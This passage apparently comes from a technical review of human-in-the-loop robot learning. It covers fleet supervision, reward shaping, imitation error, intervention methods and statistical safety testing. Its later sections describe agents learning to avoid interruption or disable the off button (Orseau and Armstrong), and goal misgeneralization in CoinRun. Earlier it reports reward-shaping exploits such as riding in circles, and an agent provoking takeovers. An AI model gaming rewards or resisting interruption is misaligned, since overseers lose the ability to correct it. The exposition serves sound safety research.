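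Tiredness could make mentors slower or less accurate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person who improves during a warm-up and then gets worse as work accumulates, and trains software to account for this when it hands over decisions. The fatigue curves are simulated, and only the person's own decisions add to their fatigue. That assumption would be more suitable for a mentor who answers requests than for one who watches for hours and rarely acts.

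If tiredness lowered the mentor's catch rate in the corridor from 99% to 95%, the expected number of falls in 1,000 random choices would rise from 2.5 to 12.5, and the chance of no falls would drop from 8% to about 1 in 300,000.

### One person for many robots

If robots ask for help, a few people can share the work of supervising a large fleet. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, measure how well a fleet uses its supervisors with a quantity they call return on human effort:

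return = (people / robots) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

Suppose 10 people supervise 100 robots, which complete 2,000 tasks for a reward of 1 each. If the people spend 500 units of time helping, the return is 0.1 × 2,000 / 501, or about 0.4. Completing the same tasks with 250 units of help would raise the return to about 0.8. Human time here includes steering and resetting, but not watching or waiting for a request.

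At every step, the software gives each robot a priority score and sends free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. The version that Hoque and colleagues recommend gives top priority to robots that have fallen or got stuck, because they can do nothing until someone resets them. It then ranks robots whose networks output different actions, followed by robots that are likely to fail soon. Early in training, the software leaves fallen robots where they are so that supervisors can steer others and produce training data.

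Hoque and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated robots and 10 programs acting as supervisors. The return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the other allocation methods. The robots also needed fewer resets, except when turning a cube in a robotic hand. The advantage was small in a physical test, where two people supervised four robot arms that pushed blocks. One reason may be that people choose freely between equally good actions, so the networks trained to copy them predict different actions and the software sends help that the robot does not need.

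The ranking does more for output than for safety, since a robot about to fall waits behind those that have already fallen. Each fall takes up five steps of a person's time for the reset, and the fleet loses the work the robot would have done. If a fall destroys the robot, both the formula and the ranking would have to change.

Even with a better ranking, several robots may need help at once. If 10 supervisors oversee 100 robots, and each robot independently needs help 5% of the time, at least one robot will have to wait at about 1% of moments. If each robot needs help 10% of the time, this happens at 42% of moments, although there are exactly enough supervisors on average. Real queues would be longer because waiting robots add to the next moment's demand. Hoque and colleagues also assume that supervisors always understand the situation immediately and can switch between robots without delay.

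Later fleets need less human help as they train. In *ARMADA* (2025), robots detect their own failures, and a few people share control of them. The intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of further training, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, an earlier system. However, ARMADA had more room to improve because its robots rewind after a failure, which made its starting rate higher. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) trains a fleet by reinforcement learning but still relies on a person to judge when a robot needs correcting.

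In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, people stop correcting the robots after an initial period. Demonstrations brought average success on five tasks to 36.3%, and human takeovers then raised it to 81.0%. As more robots were added during the takeover stage, success levelled off on two tasks and fell on a third, possibly because the operators could not monitor so many robots.

The robots then practised without takeovers. When a robot failed, the software took up to three seconds of recording from just before the end of the attempt and found similar moments in successful attempts by any robot in the fleet. It then trained the shared policy more heavily on those successful moments. Average success rose to 97.3% over 120 tests per task, run on robots that had not taken part in training. The method needs a large fleet, because with only eight robots this stage made the policy worse on two tasks.

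People still had to label every attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. In the largest run, 96 robots packed phones into boxes, a task that takes two to three minutes, for a total of about 660 robot-hours over 6.9 hours, excluding the operators' lunch break. If each attempt took two and a half minutes and each reset another 30 seconds, that would be 13,200 resets and 110 hours of human work, enough to keep 16 people busy throughout. Nobody corrects the robots during an attempt, so their failures are also not cut short. This is acceptable for a badly packed phone but would not be for a failure that nobody can undo.

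### Software that steps in before the person

Software can also save human effort by handling routine interventions, with a person as backup. *UniIntervene*, the June 2026 system that takes over when a robot's progress stalls, reduced the share of training steps under human control to 14.6%, from 34.3% with HIL-SERL.

To detect a stall, a network estimates a value V, which rises from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at success, and the software computes a risk from the last eight steps:

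R = (1 − V) × sum of 0.9^i × (0.005 − change in V, i steps ago)

The software takes over when R is zero or more, which means V has recently risen by less than about 0.005 per step. If V has stayed at 0.3 for eight steps, R is about 0.02, so the software takes over. It then searches past recordings for a similar difficulty and steers toward a better position that the robot reached afterwards.

Because this rule responds only to lack of progress, it would not trigger an intervention for a robot hurrying along the edge of the stairwell. The value network might learn to give the edge a low value, but it would need recordings of robots that fell. *UniIntervene* therefore keeps a step in its training loop for a person to flag unsafe or unfamiliar states and take over, which requires them to keep watching.

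The October 2026 successor, *UniIntervene++*, learns during training which kind of help to use. At each decision point, it can leave the robot's policy in control, steer the arm back toward a successful demonstration, or run a task-specific program that can, for example, reopen the gripper and retry a missed grasp. It receives a small penalty each time it uses help, and it must periodically leave the policy alone for a while so that the policy's unaided performance can be measured. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control grew from 36% to 91% during training.

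The researchers compared four methods on five real tasks. One of them, AutoSERL, derives its automatic help from a single demonstration.

| Method | Average success | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

UniIntervene again needed much less human control than HIL-SERL, but it did not repeat its earlier advantage in success rate (88% against 81%) on this partly different set of tasks. With UniIntervene++, people hardly steered the robot, although it still had help on 56% of its training steps. Nearly all of that help came from software, and much of it depended on the task program. Without the program, the final policy failed every test on both tasks where the researchers removed it. Some of the reduction in human control therefore depends on work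 that people or other software must do before training starts.

Training on the ring task took 131 minutes, with a person in control for 0.30% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. But the person remained the safety override, and most takeovers came early in training, when the policy could still enter unsafe states. If someone has to be ready to step in throughout, the task still requires 131 minutes of attention. They would also have nothing to do for nearly all of that time, which may be when people are most likely to react late.

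A designer could let the person leave once the early takeovers stop, but the software can do little to replace the person's oversight. It decides when to help based on the task reward and a penalty for helping, with no separate penalty for accidents. During periods without help, the policy is also in control while its ability is uncertain. A safety failure shortens the next such period, but that comes too late to prevent the failure.

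## Interventions compared with shaped rewards and demonstrations

A mentor who watches a robot for hours could instead spend that time writing a reward that guides the robot step by step, or recording demonstrations for it to copy. Either way, they would finish most of their work before training started.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

An untrained robot almost never reaches the far end of a corridor, so if it is rewarded only there, it learns nothing for a long time. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way.

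A bonus of 0.1 for every step forward is an obvious choice, but it can make the robot less likely to reach the far end as it learns. Suppose the far end is ten cells away, γ is 0.99, and the run ends with a reward of 1 when the robot arrives. Walking straight there is worth about 1.9, including the bonuses. Stepping forward and back forever is worth about 5.0, because the robot collects a bonus on every second step and loses nothing by stepping back.

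Learning agents have found loops that exploit shaped rewards. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle toward a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this reward when the agent moves from s to the next state s′:

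F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives a bonus when the potential rises and a penalty when it falls. If the potential starts at 0 and increases by 0.1 per cell, the robot's first step forward earns 0.99 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.099. Stepping back brings a penalty of 0.1, which is discounted to 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 because it comes one step later. The bonus and penalty cancel, so the robot gains nothing from the loop.

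The same cancellation happens on every route. Over three steps, the shaping rewards add up to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. Over a whole run, only −Φ(s₀) remains, provided that the potential is 0 in any state that ends the run. This amount depends only on where the robot starts, so shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. In the corridor, the last step takes the potential from 0.9 back to 0, which cancels the bonuses the robot collected on the way and leaves only the reward for arriving.

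Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying every reward by the same positive number, can make a worse policy look best in some environment.

To choose a useful potential, the designer needs a rough idea of how far each state is from the goal. The ideal potential is the state's value under the best policy, but a designer who already knew that value would have little need to train an agent. In a grid experiment that Klassen describes, each move went in the intended direction about 80% of the time, so the potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. The designer did not have to know how to reach the goal, and the agent could find a better route than any person had in mind.

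*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study of a humanoid robot learning to run, reports that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that can change the best policy. Designers who use these bonuses have to test for loops in which the agent collects the same bonus repeatedly.

### Why a penalty comes too late for the first fall

Suppose a new robot reaches the cell beside the stairwell for the first time. It hasn't tried any of the four moves there, so their scores are equal and it steps right with probability 1/4. A reward changes a score only after the robot has acted, so this probability is the same whether the penalty for falling is 1 or a million. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it either.

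One fall may be enough to teach a learner that keeps a separate score for each move in each cell. But it has to discover each hazard separately, so it could destroy 20 robots in a building with 20 similar drops. A neural network can apply what it learned at one drop to another, but it can also forget, as the Atari agents did when researchers penalised them but did not block their actions. Random exploration causes more falls, however low the score for stepping to the right becomes.

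A designer who knows about the stairwell could give that move a low score before training starts. This would protect a robot that always takes its top-scoring action. But the designer could also block the move, which would protect the robot during random exploration too.

Potential-based shaping is also limited as a safety measure because it leaves the best policy unchanged, even when that policy is reckless. Suppose the floor beside the stairwell is slippery, so that the direct route of 10 steps carries a 1% chance of a fall, while a detour of 14 steps is safe. With a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 for falling, the direct route is worth 0.99 × 0.99^10, or about 0.90, and the detour is worth 0.99^14, or about 0.87. The best policy is therefore to take the direct route, whatever potential the designer chooses. If the designer instead changes the goal by adding a penalty of 5 for a fall, the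 value of the direct route drops to about 0.85 and the detour becomes the better policy.

So a penalty can make the finished policy more careful, but the designer has to know what to penalise and choose the size of the penalty. A penalty of 2 would have been too small in this example.

A person can also give rewards live, as in TAMER. Software learns to predict the person's scores, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted score. The person only has to recognise good behaviour, and the agent has little incentive to ride in circles because it does not add up future scores. But people can only score an action after seeing it, and Teegavarapu and colleagues cite TAMER as evidence that human feedback lags behind what the agent does. TAMER therefore requires the same steady attention as blocking but does not let the person stop a dangerous action.

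### How small copying errors grow

Learning from demonstrations avoids trial and error. In plain imitation, also called behaviour cloning, the agent learns to predict what the demonstrator did in each recorded state. It does not act during training, so the danger of an accident begins when it first acts alone.

Suppose the corridor is now 100 steps long and the robot has learned to copy a person who walks down it. While the robot is on the demonstrated route, it makes a mistake on one step in 1,000. A mistake puts it in a place that the recordings do not cover, and in the worst case it never returns to the route. The chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps is about 9.5%, and on average about half the run remains when the first one happens, so the expected number of wrong steps is about 4.9. In a corridor of 200 steps, a mistake is nearly twice as likely and leads to about twice as many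 wrong steps, so the expected number is about 19.

This is called compounding error. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if an imitator makes mistakes at a rate ε in the demonstrator's states, its total cost over T steps can exceed the demonstrator's by up to T²ε, where the cost of each step is at most 1. This limit is 10 for the shorter corridor and 40 for the longer one. It is tight, because in some tasks the extra cost grows with the square of the length.

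Their remedy is DAgger, which trains the agent on the states it visits itself:

1. The agent learns from an initial set of demonstrations.
2. It runs its own policy, perhaps with the mentor choosing some of the actions.
3. The mentor records what they would have done in every state that the run passed through.
4. The agent retrains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats.

The resulting limit on the extra cost is uTε plus a constant, where T is the number of steps in the task, ε is the error rate in the states the agent visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the mentor acts from then on. If the mentor could always repair a mistake at a cost of 1 and ε were 0.001, uTε would be 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.2 for 200. This term grows in proportion to the length of the task because a mistake no longer ruins the rest of the run.

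This result assumes that the agent can learn a single policy that closely matches the mentor in all the states the agent visits during training. It also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. Most importantly for safety, u has to be small. A mentor cannot repair a fall down the stairwell, so a fall on the first step of the shorter corridor ruins the whole run and u is 100. The limit is then 100 × 100 × 0.001 = 10, the same as for plain imitation.

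DAgger also lets the agent make mistakes during training. The mentor says what the right action would have been, but when the agent is in control, it still takes its own action. HG-DAgger changed this by letting the mentor take over.

### When copying errors stay small, and when they explode

Plain imitation can do better than the T²ε limit suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies imitators trained with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises giving a low probability to something the demonstrator did. It shows that with n demonstrations and N possible policies, the chance that such an imitator departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run is at most roughly log(N)/n, however long the run is. The reward lost is at most that chance multiplied by the total reward at stake, so it grows at most in proportion to the length of the task when every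 step carries a similar reward.

The result requires a demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given state, and an imitator that uses one rule throughout the task and can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. Foster and colleagues show that when demonstrators vary their choices, growth with the square of the task's length can be unavoidable. People do vary their choices, as the GAINS operators did.

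Robots that move continuously can do much worse. If a position error grows by 10% at every step, an error of 1 millimetre becomes almost 14 metres after 100 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially like this even when the demonstrator and the system are both stable. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can always avoid exponential growth.

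The same paper shows that plain imitation avoids compounding error if the demonstrations cover nearby states widely enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies this remedy and another, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. A person who demonstrates the task only in the usual way covers few of those nearby states.

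### Why demonstrations rarely show recovery

Recordings of skilled people seldom show how to get out of trouble, a problem also seen with the delivery robot that learned by imitation and got stuck facing walls. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations. Only 3.68% of the episodes contained a recovery, in which the robot returned to an earlier, familiar position. Corrections, in which it fixed a problem by continuing with the task, appeared in 16.58%.

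Demonstrators could make mistakes on purpose and then recover from them, but these might not be the mistakes the robot makes. Its mistakes depend on what it has learned so far, so the most direct way to find them is to let it act.

In RaC, a person takes over when failure looks imminent. The first rule is to move the robot back to a familiar position (recovery) and then show it how to complete the current part of the task (correction). The second is to end the run there, because later parts of the task would start from states that the robot might not have reached alone. In a simulated assembly task, people who followed both rules recorded between one and two correction steps for every recovery step. Without the first rule, the ratio was between three and ten, so the data contained fewer and fewer recoveries.

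The recovery step undoes progress, but it lets the robot try again. A robot that succeeds on 60% of its attempts and can always get back to its starting position will succeed within three attempts 94% of the time. Returning to a familiar position is often easier to learn than the task itself, because many positions will do. Recovery doesn't help when the first failure destroys the robot, and the person in RaC still has to step in before that happens.

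### Spending the same human time in two ways

The HACO and PVP4Real experiments compared interventions with demonstrations using nearly equal human time, and interventions worked better in both. However, the policy HACO trained on demonstrations completed so few drives that it may also have been badly tuned.

Hu and colleagues compared the methods on longer tasks, using equal amounts of human-controlled data. In one task, two robot arms had to put a shirt on a hanger and hang it on a rack. Training on full demonstrations took at least twice as much data as RaC to reach the same performance, and HG-DAgger came between the two. With five hours of data, RaC succeeded in 78.3% of 60 tests. An earlier system at another laboratory reached 75% on a similar task after 5,345 demonstrations totaling about 89 hours, although differences in equipment make that comparison less reliable.

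RaC's data budget leaves out every run the robot completed without help, although a person had to watch those runs too. If the robot succeeds 78.3% of the time, a person would watch about 3.6 successful runs for every failure. RaC's advantage in human hours is therefore smaller than its advantage in data, and the gap between the two widens as the policy improves.

Recorded time also understates how much human time both methods take. Ankile and colleagues found that the session for one of their tasks, threading a cable along a route, took about three times as long as the recordings, which left out resets, placing objects and the operator's pauses. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) gives every method that interacts with its simulator the same three hours, but counts human effort only while the person is in control.

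The total time an operator spends on demonstrations is easier to measure. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports about 48 seconds for each one, including the reset, so 150 took two hours. At that rate, the 200 demonstrations that replaced live corrections in the HIL-SERL experiments would take 2 hours and 40 minutes to record. HIL-SERL finished training on most tasks in less time, and corrections gave much better results on two of the three tasks. The comparison is rough because the tasks and laboratories differ, but it suggests that operators' time was better spent on corrections.

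Software can generate many training episodes from one demonstration, an advantage that interventions lack. *Real2Sem2Real* turns one video of a person doing the task, which takes about a minute to capture, into 2,000 simulated episodes in about two and a half hours of computing. An intervention responds to a particular policy's mistake, so it becomes less relevant once the policy changes.

### The price of a live answer

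Whether a live correction is worth its cost depends partly on how researchers count. Foster and colleagues show that if a mentor has to label every state in a run, live labelling cannot generally beat the same number of demonstrations. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual states instead. They suppose that a live answer about one state costs C times as much as one step of a recorded demonstration, where C is at least 1. Their algorithm asks about one randomly chosen state from each run and updates the policy immediately. It has a better guarantee than plain imitation when C is well below

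R / μ

Here R is the total reward at stake and μ is the most reward that a single mistake can lose, like u in DAgger's limit. If the total reward is 100 and a mistake loses at most 5, a live answer can be as useful as about 20 recorded steps. If one mistake can lose all the reward, the ratio is 1, and live answers have no proven advantage. As with DAgger, the theoretical advantage of interaction is largest when mistakes are easy to repair. The mentor in this theory only labels states, so the formula omits the value of a mentor who blocks a fatal action.

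In four simulated movement tasks, Li and Zhang's algorithm often matched or beat plain imitation with half as many labelled states, and the gains were larger on harder tasks. On a walking task, they suggest that interaction would still be worthwhile if each live answer took three times as much effort as a recorded step. A trained network served as the expert, so the experiment doesn't show how the two compare in effort for people. Li and Zhang note that a short takeover may take less effort than answering separately about each state in it.

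In a study of eight people, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that participants' actions were also less efficient during takeovers than during demonstrations. They scored each action by dividing the number of steps an expert policy would need to reach the goal after that action by the number it would need after the best action, so a score of 1 is perfect. Demonstrations averaged 1.91 and interventions 3.16. This fits the earlier finding that interventions took every participant longer than demonstrations, relative to the length of the best path.

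Both measures count steps rather than minutes of human work. The averages are also sensitive to actions near the end of a task. An action that leaves the robot three steps from the goal instead of one scores 3, although it wastes only two steps. But the result is consistent enough to matter when choosing a learning method. A robot that only copies people will learn more efficient movements from demonstrations, while interventions are better for identifying which of its own behaviors to change.

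### One demonstration and no mentor

If a designer can turn a demonstration into rules for intervening, the robot may not need a mentor during training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, published in July, did this with a system called AutoSERL. A person demonstrates the task once and marks two points on the path, one at a safe distance from the target object and one where the robot is in firm contact with it. Software then intervenes during reinforcement learning in two situations:

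- If the robot's hand is more than 2 centimetres from the relevant part of the demonstrated path, the software steers it back, unless that would mean going backward. The relevant part moves along the path as the run continues, which also gets the robot moving again when it hovers in one place.
- If the robot makes almost no progress for 20 steps near the object, the software returns it to the safe point and replays the demonstration up to the point of contact.

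Once the robot completes a task with fewer than ten such interventions, the software stops intervening and the robot continues to learn alone. This matters because the demonstration may not show the best way to do the task. When the researchers left the interventions on in a drawer-opening task, success peaked and then declined.

On six tasks, including inserting plugs and hanging up objects, the robot using AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 unassisted tests after 8 to 45 minutes of training. HIL-SERL, which started with 20 demonstrations and used a human mentor, needed longer on three tasks, the same time on two and less on one. Its training took almost four hours in total, and a person had to watch throughout, while AutoSERL's took about two and a half hours. *SERL*, which started with 20 demonstrations and had no interventions, failed every test on four of the tasks after training for as long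 as AutoSERL.

The robot also learned to complete the plug task in fewer steps than its demonstrator. The demonstration took 99 steps, and the first policy to succeed in every test took 54. A policy trained only to imitate 20 demonstrations succeeded in 2 of 50 tests on the same task.

These results come from favourable conditions. In the main tests, objects and robots always started in the same places, and each task involved a single target object within about 20 centimetres. People still labelled each success by hand. In the later comparison with UniIntervene++, AutoSERL succeeded less often than HIL-SERL and still needed some human control. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one demonstration contains too little information for a robot to recover from many kinds of failure.

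AutoSERL's protection against accidents depends on the demonstrator's route. The researchers kept the demonstrated path clear of obstacles, so a robot that stays near it will usually avoid them. In the corridor, a demonstration along the far wall would keep the robot away from the stairwell. But if the demonstrator walked right beside the stairwell, the robot could fall in a single step, before the software detected that it had left the path. The software also tracks only the position of the hand, so it would not detect a spilling cup, and it stops intervening after the first good run, while the robot is still exploring. Liu and colleagues measured success and training time but did not count collisions, so their experiments don't show how well this protection works.

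### Using all three

Designers usually combine these methods. HIL-SERL uses recorded demonstrations, live corrections and a reward for success. Q-OIL combines the same three, with 10 to 20 demonstrations on a single robot arm and 25 for each two-armed task. Its bonus for steps that the mentor controls is also a shaped reward. The bonus is not potential-based, because it depends on who chose the action as well as on the states before and after, which is why Q-OIL needs a second critic to stop the robot from seeking out takeovers.

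Li and Zhang analyse a simpler combination where the agent discards every policy that contradicts the demonstrations and then asks the mentor about the states it visits. They prove that this is not much worse than using the better source alone, which helps a designer who doesn't know in advance which source is better.

*Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) reverses the order by collecting demonstrations only after a failure. It tests the robot's policy on a virtual copy of the robot, and if the policy fails there, a person gives demonstrations in virtual reality. One operator recorded two sets of demonstrations in a one-hour session and did not have to supervise the training. After retraining, average success was between 83% and 100%, even with partial demonstrations that never reached the goal. Failed attempts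 on the virtual copy could not damage the real robot, but this protection covers only the hazards that the copy includes.

For the corridor robot, a designer could record a few walks along the far wall, give a reward of 1 at the far end, and add a potential that rises with distance from the entrance. The robot would then need less practice, so someone would have to watch it for less time. The mentor would still block any step into the stairwell, because neither the recordings nor the rewards can rule it out.

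If the mentor plans to hand over to a learned blocker, a robot that starts with good habits would, like the careful Pong agent, give the blocker few examples of the move it has to stop. The designer could first have the mentor label an untrained robot's moves, blocking every dangerous one, and introduce the demonstrations afterwards.

The best method to start with depends mainly on how much harm a mistake does and whether a person can react in time. In a simulator, crashes do no damage, and a well-designed reward lets the agent practise millions of times without supervision. On a real robot, demonstrations are a good start when the person is skilled and the robot can recover from small errors. They also suit movements that are too quick to correct, such as whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. If the robot might do something irreversible while it learns, it needs a mentor or a blocker from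 its first step, or a physical barrier if events move too fast for a person.

| | Shaped reward | Demonstrations | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it prevents during training | Wasted exploration, but not the first accident | All accidents by the learner until it starts to act | Accidents that the mentor recognises and stops in time |
| What the person must know | Roughly how close each state is to the goal, and which outcomes to penalise | How to do the task well | Which actions are dangerous and, for takeovers, how to recover |
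| What the person must supply | A formula before training, or live scores in TAMER | Recordings, usually before training | Attention during training |
| How errors enter | Bonuses that make loops worthwhile, missing hazards, penalties that are too small | Small copying errors that lead to states without examples | Late, missed or clumsy interventions |
| Can the agent surpass the person? | Yes | Not reliably by copying alone, but yes if it also learns from a reward | Yes, if it learns from a reward or from the timing of interventions |
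| When to choose it first | Accidents cost nothing, as in a simulator | The person is skilled and mistakes are repairable, or the movement is too quick to correct | An accident would be irreversible and a person can react in time |

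## Testing whether the policy is safe without the mentor

A robot can finish training without an accident and still be unsafe alone, because the mentor or the blocker may have stopped mistakes that the policy never learned to avoid. Accident-free training is therefore a result of both the policy and its protection, as with the permanent filter of Oh and colleagues.

### Four numbers to report separately

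To judge the policy alone, a tester needs four numbers:

- accidents during training
- attempted accidents that the mentor or blocker stopped
- accidents of the unassisted policy
- the intervention rate over time, not just its average

Suppose two corridor robots each visit the cell beside the stairwell 10,000 times during training. Neither falls, and the mentor blocks 250 moves into the stairwell for each. The other numbers could still be very different:

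| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in training | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked moves into the stairwell | 250 | 250 |
| Intervention rate, first 1,000 visits | 24% | 2.5% |
| Intervention rate, last 1,000 visits | 0% | 2.5% |
| Falls in 1,000 unassisted visits, in a simulator | 0 | 25 |

Robot A made its mistakes early and stopped. Robot B never improved.

Attempted accidents are easy to count when the mentor blocks single actions, but after a takeover, nobody knows whether the policy would have recovered by itself. A simulator can save its state at the takeover and run the policy from there without the mentor. On a real robot, the mentor can at least record whether they stepped in because of danger or delay.

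A tester can count the unassisted policy's accidents without harm in a simulator, or with a net across the stairwell. Otherwise, the mentor can keep watching while the tester freezes the policy, ends each episode at the first block and counts that episode as a failure. The episode ends there because, if it continued, the robot would be in a position that the mentor had chosen. Until the first block, the robot has acted entirely alone, so the share of episodes that end in a block or a fall estimates how often the unassisted policy would have an accident, as long as the mentor blocks only real dangers.

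### When a falling intervention rate misleads

The intervention rate depends on the mentor as well as the robot. Suppose the robot attempts 20 dangerous moves per 1,000 visits. A mentor who catches 99% of them blocks about 20, while a tired mentor who catches only half of them blocks 10. The intervention rate halves even though the policy is the same. In the corridor, the ten missed moves would end in falls and reveal the problem, but a car that drifts out of its lane often gets back without hitting anything, so on a road the lower rate could be mistaken for progress.

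A mentor who trusts the robot more also intervenes less, like the people in Zhu and colleagues' study who waited to see whether the car would recover. Software that rarely asks for help may make this worse. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking infrequent requests to a loss of situational awareness, and excessive or badly timed ones to "alert fatigue". To check for this, researchers can show the mentor the same recordings at the start and end of training and ask when they would step in. If the answers have changed, part of the change in the intervention rate comes from the mentor.

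The robot may also have moved to easier situations. If a car needs help on 10% of steps at junctions and 1% on straight roads, it needs help on 5.5% of steps overall when it spends half its time at junctions. If it spends only a tenth of its time there, the overall rate drops to 1.9%, though its driving hasn't improved. Reporting the rate separately for each kind of situation would show that neither rate had changed.

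### How many clean episodes are enough

If a policy has an accident in a fraction p of episodes, its chance of completing n independent episodes without one is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A policy with a higher accident rate would complete n episodes without an accident less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the rate after n accident-free episodes. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications, for series of more than 30 patients.

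To show that the accident rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 clean episodes. One accident raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the test has to be longer:

| Accident rate to rule out | Episodes needed with no accidents | Episodes needed with one accident | Duration of the clean test at one minute per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 50 hours |
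| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 500 hours |

Even an accident rate of 1 in 10,000 episodes may be too high. A fleet that completed 1,000 episodes a day would average one accident every ten days.

A policy also has to be much safer than the target to be likely to pass. A policy with a true accident rate of 1 in 100,000 episodes has a 74% chance of completing 30,000 episodes without an accident.

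The tester has to choose the length of the test in advance and count every attempt. Suppose a team retrains its policy after each failed test and retests it, but the true rate stays at 1 in 10,000. Each test has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance of at least one pass in ten tests is 40%. A team that plans for up to five tests can allow each a 1% chance of a lucky pass. The bound is then 4.6/n, and each test needs 46,000 clean episodes.

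The episodes must also be independent and resemble the robot's later work. In a simulator without randomness, a policy that always takes its top-scoring action repeats the same episode whenever it starts from the same position, so thirty thousand episodes from ten starting positions include only ten different ones. If the policy keeps learning, the earlier episodes tested an older version of it.

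### How interruptions change what the agent learns

Interventions can also change which policy earns the agent the most reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry in boxes from outside. Carrying is more important, so it earns 1 and sorting earns 0.6. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. If both jobs take equally long, carrying earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong also worry that an agent could learn to disable the button people use to interrupt it.

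Their solution begins with how the software carries out an interruption. It makes the agent follow a different policy for a while, and the agent records the forced actions as its own. Whether the interruptions then bias the agent depends on its learning rule. Two classic rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, move the score of an action toward different targets:

Q-learning: r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

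Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a_next)

Here a_next is the action the agent actually takes in the next state s′, even if a person forces it. Q-learning instead uses the highest-scoring action in s′. Sarsa therefore learns how good an action is if the interruptions continue, while Q-learning learns how good it is if they never happen again.

Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the difference with two states and γ = 0.5. In state 1, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a earns 1 and leads to state 2, where a earns 1 again. Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and always choosing b is worth 1.8. If a person forces the agent to take b at least half the time in state 2, where b earns nothing, always choosing a is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa then learns to choose b, which keeps the agent out of state 2 and so avoids the interruptions, while Q-learning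 still learns to choose a.

The same property could make Sarsa overestimate how safe a state is when a mentor intervenes there. If the mentor always steers the robot safely past the stairwell, the value Sarsa learns for the cell beside the stairwell is correct only while the mentor is present.

Safe Sarsa removes Sarsa's bias with a small change. Its target uses a new action sampled from the agent's own policy instead of the forced action. HACO's critic does the same, but without a penalty its agent still provoked takeovers, because an unbiased target does not remove bias that comes from labels or rewards.

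The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa require a finite number of states, each of which the agent can reach from every other, so they don't apply if a fall can destroy the robot. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, so some interruptions have to fail. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, a press of the button takes effect with probability 1 − c/log t at step t, where c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps. A smaller c lowers this share but cannot make it zero.

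A mentor beside a stairwell could not accept blocks that sometimes fail. But if every block works, Q-learning's score for the blocked move remains a guess unless a penalty or label supplies it. Orseau and Armstrong's result therefore doesn't replace testing the policy without the mentor. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether their approach extends to methods that search for a policy directly, such as PPO.

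### Whether agents ask before the mistake

An agent that asks for help could keep some protection after the mentor stops watching, but only if it asks in time. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training with PPO, the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels it could be anywhere, but the agent ignored it and kept heading right. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards.

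A second agent, trained on the test levels, served as the mentor. The first agent asked for help when it was uncertain which action to take, and the researchers tried five measures of uncertainty on 1,000 levels. With all five, the agent did better than it did without help, even when it asked rarely. But it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and seldom when it encountered the coin in the middle of a level.

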